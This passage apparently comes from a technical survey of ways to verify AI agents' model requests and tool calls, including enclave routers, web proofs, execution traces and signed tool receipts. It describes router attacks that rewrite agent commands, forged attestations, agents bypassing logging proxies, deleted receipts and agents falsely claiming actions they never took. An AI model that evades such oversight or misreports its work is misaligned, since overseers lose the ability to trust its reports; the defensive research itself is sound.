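On the firm's side, the agent talks to a small program on the same machine, the sidecar, which carries out the attestation check. If anything fails, the sidecar sends nothing. Otherwise a request goes through these steps:

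1. The sidecar encrypts the request to the enclave. The host carries the data but can't read it.
2. The enclave decrypts the request and asks the host which provider and account to use. It passes on the firm's router key and a few labels, but none of the conversation.
3. The host replies with the name of a provider and a key for it. It can't give a network address, because the permitted addresses are part of the measured program.
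4. The enclave connects to the provider, checks its certificate and forwards the body of the request unchanged.
5. It returns the reply byte for byte and tells the host how many tokens to bill for.

The enclave protects each piece of a reply as it arrives, because a coding agent may act on the beginning of the reply before a signature at the end arrives. If the connection breaks, the end marker is missing, so the client can tell that the reply is incomplete.

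The operator still learns quite a lot. It sees the size and timing of requests and replies, the provider, the account, the token count and whether the request succeeded. Xie and colleagues call this the leakage, L, and define secrecy relative to it. Suppose there are two possible requests, b₀ and b₁, with L(b₀) = L(b₁), and a secret coin toss β decides which one the client sends. The content is secret if the host's guess β′ is almost no better than chance:

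|Pr(β′ = β) − ½| ≈ 0

The definition doesn't cover requests that differ in length, and length can reveal what a message says. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which an observer recovered the lengths of individual tokens from encrypted traffic and used them to reconstruct text. A router operator is well placed to do this because all the traffic passes through its machines. AEGIS doesn't yet add padding to hide the lengths.

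### Tests, speed and a small audit

All four attacks from the study by Liu and colleagues worked on an ordinary router: changing a command, swapping a package name, attacking only under certain conditions and copying secrets. All four failed on AEGIS because the host never had the readable text, so it couldn't change the reply even when the conditions for a hidden trigger were met. Three other attacks on AEGIS also failed: having the host name an unknown provider, redirecting a request to an attacker's machine, and giving the sidecar a different certificate after the check.

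For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same forwarding code took 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave added about 2 milliseconds, while a model call takes around a second. Opening a connection took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, which is still modest for a request that size. In tests with three real services, all 100 requests to each succeeded. One of the three, OpenRouter, is itself a router, so the protection ended there and OpenRouter could read the requests it received.

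AEGIS's forwarding code is 851 lines long, which a programmer could read in about a day. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source router with an enclave. That router converts and processes requests inside the enclave, so even a perfect attestation wouldn't show that it had passed them on unchanged.

A small firm might have nobody who can read 851 lines of security code, so Xie and colleagues tested coding agents as auditors. They planted ten faults in a small version of the code. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because a malicious author would work hard to disguise a fault, and Aun and colleagues showed that disguise can work well against an automated scan.

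AEGIS also requires the operator to record each release in a public transparency log, which makes it hard to secretly give one customer a special version.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. The hardware will produce a valid signature even for the measurement of a program that sends a copy of every invoice to a stranger. Evidence that a program is harmless comes only from the people or agents who read its source code. If the firm accepts m* from the operator without such a review, it can check that the running program matches m*, but it has no evidence that the program is harmless.

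The firm also relies on code outside the 851 lines, including the base system and network tools in the enclave, the sidecar, and the software that builds the program. Xie and colleagues suggest that the community could review these shared parts once for everybody, but someone still has to do that review.

AEGIS assumes that the model provider is honest. The enclave can confirm that it is connected to the provider's domain, but the provider could still substitute a cheaper model or keep the prompts. It also assumes sound hardware. The proof of secrecy makes this dependence explicit. Write A for an attacker's advantage over guessing or its chance of success. Then

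A(learn the content) ≤ A(read the enclave) + A(change what the program does) + A(forge a quote) + A(break the client's connection) + A(break the provider's connection)

The guarantee is useful only if every term on the right is tiny. If the operator can forge a quote, the sidecar will send the request to a fake enclave, however carefully the 851 lines were written.

*TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware. The agent and the router act together as one client and share the encryption keys, so neither can write a request alone. Only the agent can read the full reply. Building a request this way added 0.19 seconds of computation, and the provider doesn't have to change anything. But the system assumes that the router follows the protocol even while trying to learn the agent's secrets, and the routers that rewrote commands in the study probably wouldn't follow it.

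### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly since 2025, often with cheap equipment. The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM, from a team at the Belgian university KU Leuven, extracted data from protected servers with an older type of memory, using an interposer that cost less than 50 euros.

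In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the newer DDR5 memory in current servers. It can extract the keys that sign attestations, which let an attacker produce valid quotes for a program running outside any enclave. Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) repeats an account in which the attack takes three minutes. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, as a dishonest operator already does.

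TEE.fail only observed the memory, but DDRop, from September 2026, interferes with it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 worth of parts that makes the memory ignore selected writes. The processor then accepts the old data because it still decrypts correctly, and the encryption in these servers doesn't show whether data is current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack of its kind to change protected data on a fully updated system using Intel TDX, one of the main enclave designs for cloud servers.

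On TDX, the researchers replaced the recorded measurement of a program they controlled with that of a trusted one. The hardware then signed the false measurement, and a client that followed every step of the attestation check would have accepted it. Intel's optional stronger memory protection blocks some of DDRop's other effects but does not prevent this one.

SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories after the disclosure of TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that its products are not meant to resist them. This is a defensible engineering decision, since protecting large amounts of memory more thoroughly would slow servers down. But it fits badly with the promise that customers need not trust whoever runs the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues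 point out that a technician, someone in the supply chain or a government order could provide the brief access an attacker needs.

Other attacks work entirely in software, without physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious host forge valid attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software can extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An attacker with that secret can run old firmware while claiming to run the latest, corrected version. Firmware updates therefore don't necessarily restore trust in a chip whose secret has leaked.

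How far an overseer can rely on attestation depends heavily on who has physical access to the servers. A supplier that owns its servers can insert an interposer itself. One that rents machines from a large cloud company would need help from someone there, so its attestation is better evidence that it hasn't tampered with the system. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which the Intel and AMD attacks above did not target. However, Amazon both provides the Nitro hardware and signs the quote, so the firm has to trust Amazon instead of the router's operator. That is probably an improvement for a customer of an unknown router, but it doesn't help someone worried about Amazon.

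### Private Cloud Compute

AEGIS protects a request only on its way to the model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, also protects requests while the model processes them. In the design Apple published in 2024, the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. The model runs on those servers, which are not supposed to keep any of the request after replying. Outside researchers can examine the published software.

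Xie and colleagues compare AEGIS with attested services of this general type. In both, the client runs the check before releasing any data. The attested service covers the whole system that runs the model, so no downstream provider receives plain text. But the user can only use the models the service offers, and there are far more than 851 lines of code to examine.

Apple also had advantages that most suppliers lack. It makes the devices that perform the check, designed the chips in the servers and runs the service, so it could change every part at once, and users don't have to do anything. But because Apple controls both the system and the check on it, independent researchers are the main outside control. For an enterprise that wants to know what a supplier does with its agent's data, the important part of the design is that outsiders can inspect the software that received the request.

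### What an ordinary tool server would need

A mail service could offer the design firm something similar. It would have to make several changes:

- The encrypted connection would have to end inside the enclave. Many web services decrypt traffic earlier, for example in a system that spreads requests over several machines, and that system could read the invoice.
- The service would have to publish the code that handles the invoice, or at least the finished program, and put each release in a public log. For a company whose code is its main asset, this may be the hardest step.
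- The firm's client would have to check the quote before sending a tool call. MCP has no standard way to do this, so the firm would need something like the sidecar.
- The measured program would have to fix where data may go. An enclave that can send the invoice to any address the operator chooses protects very little.
- The service would need a safe way to store data. AEGIS remembers nothing between requests, but a mail service has to keep a queue. A dishonest host could restore an old copy of the queue, and the enclave might then send the same invoice twice.

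Every update would also produce a new measurement and require a new review. AEGIS limits this work by keeping billing and account management outside the enclave. A mail service could do the same, but its protected part would still be larger because it has to build emails and handle failed deliveries.

Li and colleagues note that intermediaries for tools, such as Zapier and Pipedream, which connect agents to many web services, can read and alter requests just as model routers can. These intermediaries also translate each request into the form the receiving service expects, so an enclave that forwards bytes unchanged couldn't replace them. The reviewer would have to check the translation for every service.

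If a mail service did all this, the firm could read the program, see that it stores nothing after delivery, and confirm that this program received the invoice. As long as the hardware is sound and the review was competent, that would be evidence that the program kept no hidden copy, which testing the service's replies could not provide.

The evidence would cover only what happens inside the enclave. To deliver the invoice, the program must pass it to the customer's mail provider, which the attestation doesn't cover. The same is true of a payment tool that sends an instruction to a bank, or a booking tool that contacts a hotel. The enclave can record what it sent and what came back, but the other company writes the reply, so the record doesn't prove that the reply is true. The host can also refuse to carry any message, including one telling the firm that delivery failed.

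## Proving what a remote service replied without its cooperation

Few mail services will rebuild their systems around an enclave to reassure one small client like the design firm. But the firm still has the reply it received over an ordinary TLS connection, and it will sometimes want to show that reply to someone else. Suppose the firm's customer says that invoice 1047 never arrived and refuses to pay a late fee. The firm wants to prove that the mail service replied "sent". Its own log is weak evidence because the firm could have edited it, and a recording of the encrypted connection is no better.

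### Why a recording of the connection proves nothing

Both ends of a TLS connection have the same session keys. The sender of each message m uses one of them, k, to compute a short check value, the tag t:

t = MAC(k, m)

The receiver checks the tag with the same key that the sender used to compute it. The firm knows that it didn't write the reply itself, so it can conclude from a valid tag that the mail service did. A judge can't rule out that the firm, which also has the key, typed "sent" into the recording and computed a matching tag. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a recording to a screenshot of a bank balance, which nobody accepts as proof.

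If the mail service signed its replies, the firm could prove what they said, but the service would have to agree to sign them. A web proof works without that agreement by adding a witness, the notary, to the connection while it is running. The notary can't be added afterwards, because by then the firm has had the whole key and could have forged the replies.

TLSNotary is an open-source project that develops software for web proofs, which many people call zkTLS. According to TLSNotary (2025), the idea goes back to a post on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013, when people could not trade bitcoins for bank money without an intermediary.

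### How a web proof works

For the firm, a web proof would go like this:

1. The firm's client and the notary open the connection to the mail service together. Each contributes a secret number, and neither learns the other's. To the mail service, this looks like an ordinary connection from the firm.
2. They encrypt the request and check the reply jointly, because each has only a share of the session keys. The client can read the reply, but the notary can't.
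3. The client commits to the request and the reply. A commitment works much like a hash: it fixes the data without revealing them.
4. The notary signs the commitments, which also cover the identity of the server.
5. When the dispute arises, the firm discloses the parts it chooses, such as the customer's address and the word "sent", and keeps its API key hidden.
6. The verifier, here the judge, checks the notary's signature and confirms that the disclosed parts fit the commitments.

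Step 1 relies on a convenient property of the key exchange in TLS. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, explain the mathematics. Let G be a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The mail service has a secret number s and publishes S = s·G. The client and the notary choose secret numbers c and n, and the client sends the mail service the sum c·G + n·G. The mail service multiplies this by s and gets the shared secret:

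s·(c·G + n·G) = c·S + n·S

The client can compute c·S and the notary can compute n·S, but neither knows the sum. They use a garbled circuit to derive the session keys from the sum without either of them seeing it. One party writes the calculation as a network of simple logic gates and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random label. It then encrypts each gate's output so that only the right pair of input labels decrypts it. The other party runs the network without learning what the labels stand for.

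TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports that proving an exchange with a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte reply takes 3.6 seconds over a simulated fibre connection and 14.5 seconds over cable. Most of the delay on slow connections comes from uploading about 30 megabytes of garbled circuits before the TLS connection opens.

A newer variant, proxy mode, took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds in the same tests. In this mode, the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the firm and the mail service and records it, but cannot read it. The client then proves that it has the secret behind the session's keys and that the recorded traffic fits those keys. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

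Proxy mode is faster, but it gives the client the complete session keys, so a client that could also divert the notary's connection to a machine of its own could forge the replies. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) recommends the slower mode when a lot is at stake. The connection also reaches the mail service from the notary's address instead of the firm's, and many websites block addresses in data centres.

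Both modes depend on TLS 1.2, the ageing protocol version that TLSNotary supports. PSE's *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from the tool's developers, lists full support for the newer TLS 1.3 as paused. A supplier that switched off TLS 1.2 would end web proofs of its replies, perhaps without knowing that anyone made them.

### A web proof for invoice 1047

With a web proof, the firm could show that the mail service received a request to email this customer and replied "sent". The mail service couldn't plausibly deny this later. But the proof would be just as valid if the reply were false. It can't show that the email reached the customer, or that the mail service kept no copy and sent none elsewhere, because delivery, storage and forwarding happen outside the connection that the notary witnessed.

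Proving that a client sent a particular PDF is difficult because the proof requires a lot of upload for each kilobyte sent. The TLSNotary project estimated that its 2025 version would need about 25 megabytes of upload per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte the client sends. A 100-kilobyte invoice would therefore need about a gigabyte of upload.

The firm would do better to send the email normally and then make a web proof of a short request for its status. By then the mail service may also have recorded whether the customer's mail system accepted the message, which is more useful than a record that it was sent, though this is still only the mail service's record. The customer's mailbox would be an independent source, but only someone who can log in to it can make a web proof of its contents.

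A victim of postmark-mcp could also have used a status request. Postmark's records listed the publisher's hidden address, and a web proof of those records would have let the victim show them to the police or an insurer without asking Postmark to vouch for them.

### VET: proofs for a whole agent

If the firm runs its own client, it doesn't need a web proof to convince itself of what the mail service replied. If it rents the platform its agent runs on, it has to trust the platform's report of the reply. *VET Your Agent*, by Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues at Oxford (2025), treats this platform, the host, as an adversary that can swap the model, change the agent's inputs or invent its outputs. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents to make money.

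VET stands for verifiable execution traces. It starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model (the core) and each of its tools, and states how to check each one:

AID = ((Core, V_Core), {(t, V_t) for every tool t})

Each V contains what a verifier needs to check that part. For a web proof, the document includes the notary's public key, the server's address and the hashes of two small functions, one that turns the agent's text into a web request and one that turns the reply back into text. If the document didn't specify the first function, a host could add its own instructions to the prompt and still present a valid proof of a real reply. The hash of the whole document is the agent's ID, so a host that changes the model or the notary creates a different agent.

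The execution trace records what the agent did:

τ = ((y⁰, T⁰), (y¹, T¹), …, (yⁿ, Tⁿ))

Here yʲ is the model's output at step j, and Tʲ lists the tools called at that step with their inputs and results. The verifier checks the proof for each part, then checks that the parts are consistent with each other.

Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined check is sound against any attacker that each individual proof can withstand. But if one tool's proof depends on an enclave, someone who can break that enclave can give the agent false data, and the rest of the trace will still pass verification.

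The researchers recommend an enclave proxy for public data, such as market prices. The proxy forwards the call and signs what went through. It is fast but handles all the data in plain text. For calls that contain passwords, API keys or private prompts, they prefer web proofs, which keep these secrets hidden from the notary.

They measured both on five models, with 500-byte requests and 1-kilobyte replies. The agent and the notary ran on separate Google Cloud machines. To save time, the agent prepared the connection for the next call while the current call was running.

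| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Web proof, first call | Web proof, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Grigor and colleagues report that a call with a web proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. The first call took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long, but by the 32nd call only one of the five models was still below three times, and the smallest model took almost eight times as long. The overhead grows because the agent sends the whole conversation again with every call, so each connection has to carry more data than the last. Summarising older parts of the conversation would reduce that data. The comparison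 somewhat overstates the overhead of later calls, because the direct times come from a single short call, and a direct call would also slow down as the conversation grew.

The test network was also nearly ideal, with the notary 5 milliseconds away over a connection of about 5 gigabits per second. An agent in a data centre might see similar times, but one on a laptop in the firm's office would probably see times closer to TLSNotary's figures for cable.

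VeriTrade, a demonstration agent, trades cryptocurrency. It fetches prices and market sentiment through an enclave proxy, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to do, makes a web proof of the answer and publishes the trace with the trade. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through an enclave proxy. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally. Anyone can check that the model, not the host, made the decision, but this doesn't show whether the decision was good.

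### What VET takes for granted

VET assumes that every outside service behaves as specified and does not collude with the host. These assumptions are a reasonable way to isolate the problem of dishonest hosts, but they leave the firm's original problem unsolved. The trace can prove that the mail service replied "sent", and VET assumes that the reply is true.

The host can also withhold records. It could ask the model for a trading decision five times and publish only the answer it liked best, and that answer would have a valid proof. A verifier cannot tell whether it has received all the traces. The completeness property that Grigor and colleagues require does not address this, because it means only that honest runs always pass the check.

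The scheme also doesn't show that a proof is recent. A host that never emailed a reminder could present last month's "sent" reply as proof that it had, unless the disclosed text showed that the reply was for a different email. The researchers suggest adding cryptographic timestamps.

### If the notary helps the client cheat

A client and a notary that collude have both shares of the session keys, so they can write any reply they like and compute valid tags for it, as a client can do alone in ordinary TLS. *Introducing Proxy Mode* says that a colluding notary "could attest to fabricated sessions", and this applies to both modes. The zero-knowledge proof in zkTLS doesn't prevent this, because it shows that the disclosed excerpt matches the transcript the notary signed, but not that the transcript came from a real session.

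The surest remedy is for the person who needs convincing to act as the notary. The firm's customer could do this, but only by being online when the request is made. A judge who hears the case months later has to rely on somebody else as notary, and should ask who chose and paid them.

TLSNotary suggests requiring separate attestations from several independent notaries, so that a dishonest client would have to corrupt most of them. If each notary witnesses a session of its own, the firm has to repeat the request for each one. This is harmless when the request only checks the status of an email, but repeating a request to send the invoice could send it several times.

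Running the notary inside an enclave makes it harder for the operator to sign invented sessions. When Grigor and colleagues tried this, a session of 32 calls took 152 seconds instead of 136. The firm would then also have to trust the hardware, but a broken enclave would not by itself expose the firm's data, because the notary never has the data in readable form.

Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, needs to confirm that a buyer has made a payment. In 2026 it replaced the web proofs it used for this with an enclave. The check now takes less than a second instead of about thirty, but the enclave receives the user's login token and reads the payment service's whole reply.

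TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) argues that Peer made forgery harder but weakened privacy. Peer alone used to hold the key that signed each confirmation, but a forger would now have to subvert Amazon, which runs the enclave. The enclave also receives the user's login, which used to go only to the payment service. TLSNotary says that it isn't neutral, and Peer's thirty-second figure came from software older than today's proxy mode. The paper is still right about privacy, because a user who never hands over the login has much less to lose if the enclave fails.

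### Payment only after proof

Some designers want to attach money to such proofs. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, observe that agents usually pay for a service before anyone knows whether it did the work. TessPay reverses the order:

1. The user approves a record of the task, the items and price, and the terms of payment.
2. The money goes into escrow, held by a program on a blockchain.
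3. The agent does the task. A notary witnesses the handover of the task, the call to the model and the call to the outside service.
4. A group of validators checks these web proofs, along with evidence of the agent's identity and code. The result is a "Proof of Task Execution", and its hash goes on the blockchain.
5. The escrow program pays the agent if the proof is valid and refunds the user if it isn't.

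TessPay requires more checking for larger payments. Below $10, it may skip the web proof and settle many payments together. From $10 to $1,000, every transaction needs a web proof. Above $1,000, TessPay requires several notaries or an enclave attestation, and a longer wait before the payment becomes final.

TessPay is so far a design. Goenka and colleagues give no measurements of its speed, cost or resistance to attack, so their paper doesn't show whether a proof would cost too much for a $10 purchase.

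The name "Proof of Task Execution" is also too strong. If the design firm paid an agent this way to email invoice 1047, the mail service's "sent" reply would release the money even if the email bounced a minute later. A web proof from somewhere closer to the effect, such as the customer's mailbox, would be a better condition for payment.

Goenka and colleagues also present the enclave as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Attestation is poor protection against this, because an unaltered program can still follow malicious instructions hidden in an email.

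### Zero-knowledge proofs of the agent's own work

Could an agent prove what it did without a notary or an enclave? For its own program, in principle, yes. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program P and produces a proof π along with the output y. Anyone can then compute

Verify(vk, C_P, x, y, π)

where vk is a public verification key, C_P is a commitment to the program and x is the public part of its input. If the check succeeds, that program really produced y from x and some private input, which stays hidden. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use the commitment C_P as the agent's identity, so a host that changes the code can't produce a valid proof. They report that checking a proof takes milliseconds.

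Producing a proof takes far more computation, especially if it covers the running of the model itself. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds for each output of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, and put the overhead of such proofs at 100 to 10,000 times the original computation. A web proof of one call to Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, which is roughly 130,000 times larger than LeNet-5, took about 3 seconds. Newer systems for proving a model's computation may be faster, but would have to be enormously faster to cover a large model.

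Even if a proof of the agent's computation took no compute to produce, it would not replace the notary when the agent uses someone else's service. The mail service's reply is an input to the agent's program. The proof can show what the program did with the reply "sent", but not whether that reply came from the mail service or the host made it up.

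## Signed receipts for tool calls, and who should sign them

If the mail service signed its replies, the design firm wouldn't need a notary to prove what they contained. Developers have published about a dozen formats for such receipts in the past two years. The formats record much the same facts and differ mainly in who holds the signing key, which determines whose false statements a receipt can expose.

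### A receipt for invoice 1047

Suppose the mail service signs a receipt for the email with invoice 1047. With invented values, it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email` |
| Hash of the input | 3b7e…91c4 |
| Hash of the output | a05d…2f18 |
| Status | success |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:07 UTC |
| Signer's key | mail-service-key-3 |
| Signature | 64 bytes, computed from all the fields above |

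The input is everything the agent filled in, including the customer's address and the invoice. The output is the reply "sent". Receipts usually contain hashes instead of the data, which keeps them small and reveals less if they leak. Both sides have to format the data identically before hashing, because listing the subject line before the address would change the hash. Most formats therefore fix an order for the fields.

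A hash only helps someone who has the original data. If the firm hashes its own copy of the call and gets 3b7e…91c4, the mail service received exactly what the agent sent. The victims of postmark-mcp could not have learned where their emails went from a Postmark receipt with only a hash of the request. If the receipt had also listed the recipients, they would have seen the publisher's address.

The firm also has to know that mail-service-key-3 belongs to the mail service. Some receipts include the public key needed to check them, but a forger can sign a fake receipt and include the matching key. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, calls a signature that verifies only under a key included in the receipt "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. The firm should get the key from somewhere the forger doesn't control,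 such as an address on the mail service's website.

### The agent's runtime signs: NabaOS

The simplest place for the signing key is the runtime, the program that runs the agent and carries out the model's tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system called NabaOS that works this way. After each call, the runtime signs a receipt and gives the model the output and the receipt's number. The model doesn't get the key, so it can't create a receipt for a call it never made.

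The runtime then checks the model's answer against the receipts. It asks the model to label each factual claim as a tool result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. For a tool result, it looks up the receipt and compares counts, names and other facts taken from the output. If the agent writes "I have emailed the invoice" and no receipt for `send_email` exists, the runtime warns the user.

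Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 errors of each type.

| Planted error | Share NabaOS detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
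| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the errors overall and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. The best alternative, a small classifier trained on features of the text, detected 68% and flagged 10%. NabaOS added about 12 milliseconds per answer.

The six error types in the table were equally common, so the overall rate should be their average, about 87%, rather than the reported 91%. The errors were also of the kinds that the receipts were designed to expose, and Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler. Even so, the advantage over methods that look only at the text is large, and it makes sense that a record of what the tools returned is better evidence than the wording of an answer.

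These receipts are of little use outside the firm. NabaOS signs with HMAC, which uses the same key to make and check a signature, so anyone who can check a receipt could also have forged it. Whoever controls the runtime also controls the key, so a firm that rents its agent platform would get receipts signed by the company whose reports it wants to check.

NabaOS also doesn't check whether the tool's output is true. Answers it marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned wrong data. If the mail service replies "sent" without sending anything, NabaOS will confirm that the agent reported the reply correctly.

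### A proxy on the overseer's side signs

If an agent keeps its own logs, attackers who take over the agent can rewrite them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST lists the integrity of audit trails as a gap and calls for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. One way to provide such logs is to keep the signing key in a proxy, a separate program that all tool calls pass through.

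Agent Receipts, an open format by Otto Jongerius, uses a proxy between the MCP client and the tool server to sign a receipt for each call and link the receipts in a hash chain. In *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt*, Jongerius describes routing GitHub's tool server through the proxy. Unlike NabaOS's HMAC signatures, the signatures in Agent Receipts use a private and a public key, so outsiders can check a receipt without being able to forge one.

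The main type of receipt in Farley's format instead records whether the firm's own rules allowed a call, refused it, limited its rate or held it for a person's approval. It can also include a hash of the rules in force. If the firm publishes the rules, an outsider can recompute the hash and confirm which version applied. The format is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and has no official standing. The version of August 2026 expires in March 2027.

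For invoice 1047, a receipt marked "allow" would show that the firm's proxy permitted the email, but not that the mail service received the request or sent anything. Farley says such a receipt "records permission, not performance" and requires a separate receipt, issued after the mail service replies, to record what happened next.

Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents produces similar receipts. In the example in Microsoft's *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts*, the rules let an agent read data but not delete files. The agent reads data twice and tries once to delete a file, and the software signs and chains a receipt for each of the three. The example creates its own receipts, although Farley's draft lists the toolkit as only reading receipts from other programs.

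Microsoft says that deleting a receipt breaks the chain. That is true of the first two receipts in the example, but deleting the third, which records the attempt to delete a file, leaves the chain intact. Farley points out that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. To make its deletion detectable, the signer has to commit to the number of receipts and the last hash, and store that commitment where the signer can't later change it.

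### Epistemic Guard

A newer proxy, Epistemic Guard, also compares the agent's claims with its receipts. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, released the results in November. The proxy starts each tool server itself and removes the signing key from the settings that the server can read. It distinguishes four outcomes:

- The tool ran and reported success.
- The tool ran and reported an error.
- The server rejected the request before running the tool.
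- The server crashed during the call.

Only a receipt for a successful call can support a claim such as "I have sent the invoice". If the server crashes, the proxy assumes that the tool may have run but doesn't count the call as a success. This is sensible for accidental failures, although the firm still has to find out whether the invoice was sent.

Epistemic Guard uses a small language model to look for claims of completed actions in the agent's answer, and ordinary code to match those claims with the receipts. It correctly classified 93.2% of 250 stored examples, 122 of which contained an unsupported claim. Two much larger language models, given the same information and asked to judge the answers, classified 86.8% and 86.4% correctly.

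It did considerably worse on 60 new examples, in which real models used tools through the proxy. It caught 25 of the 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 true ones, for an accuracy of 76.7%. One of the larger models scored 80.0%, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Six of the false alarms involved tools whose names the software didn't recognise, and the other seven were honest reports that an action had failed.

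Without the receipts, the software classified only 58.3% of the new examples correctly. False alarms would be a nuisance in everyday use, where most reports are true. If the firm's agent made 1,000 such reports a day and ten were false, at the live rates the software would give nine or ten correct warnings and about 380 wrong ones. Maxwell accepts this because a false alarm only makes the agent retry once, while a missed false claim can corrupt later work. That is reasonable if software handles the warnings, but a person would soon ignore them.

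Epistemic Guard currently works only with tool servers that run locally, unless the overseer adds a bridge for remote ones. Maxwell concedes that a server falsely reporting success "yields a validly signed false receipt".

### Why use a proxy anyway

Proxies have large practical advantages. The design firm can install one today without asking any supplier, and get receipts in one format for every tool the proxy covers. A proxy can also stop a forbidden call, whereas the mail service issues a receipt only after it has acted on the request, when a wrongly addressed invoice may already have gone out.

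The firm has to stop the agent from bypassing the proxy. An agent that can run commands on its computer may be able to contact the mail service directly, and the proxy would have no record of the call. Calls to hosted tools also bypass the proxy.

It also matters who runs the proxy. The firm can catch an agent that invents a call if it runs the proxy itself, but if the agent platform runs it, the platform can sign whatever it likes.

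### The agent and the server both sign: Signet

Signet, an open-source project by William Hou, gives the agent and the tool server their own keys. The agent signs its request, including a hash of the values it filled in. Before acting, the server can check that the request is recent, comes from a trusted key, is meant for this server and matches what the agent signed. The server then signs a record that combines the agent's receipt with a hash of its reply.

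This lets the mail service reject an invoice altered in transit before it sends the email. The service also has a request signed by the agent if the firm later claims that it never asked for the email. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes another format with two signatures, in which the party that carries out the call signs the record and the caller can sign it too.

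Two signatures prove less if one party made both. Signet can run as a proxy in front of a server that doesn't support it. The proxy then adds the second signature locally, so the receipt contains no evidence from the server. A reader needs to check who holds each key before relying on the number of signatures.

Signet doesn't help against an API router that changes the account number before the call reaches the agent, because the agent and the mail service then both sign the wrong number.

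### The receiving service signs alone: Sello

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that neither the agent nor the company running it should keep the record of what the agent did. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the call records it in a signed receipt. The agent needs no signing key, and the overseer gets the receipts through a public log instead of through the agent's platform.

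Publishing receipts creates a privacy problem, so Sello encrypts them. The firm creates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt data, and a private key, with which only the firm can decrypt it. The public key goes into the access token that lets the agent use the mail service, and the organisation that issues the token signs it. For invoice 1047, the rest works as follows:

1. The agent calls `send_email` and presents the token.
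2. The mail service checks the issuer's signature on the token and sends the email.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the input and output, the status and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the firm's public key, which it takes from the token.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It submits the result to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof. Independent witnesses also sign the log's root, so the log's operator can't quietly rewrite old entries.

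The entry in the log therefore has the form

receipt = Sign(mail service's private key, Encrypt(firm's public key, contents))

The firm retrieves it without involving the agent's platform. The firm computes the hash of the token and requests all log entries labelled with that hash. It then checks each inclusion proof, looks up the mail service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

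The token has to carry the key because the mail service has no other reliable way to find it. If the agent supplied a key with its request, a compromised agent could supply someone else's, and the firm couldn't read the receipt. Changing the key in the token would invalidate the issuer's signature. This protection depends on the issuer, because a platform that issued its own tokens could put in its own key, or give the agent a second token that the firm doesn't know to look for.

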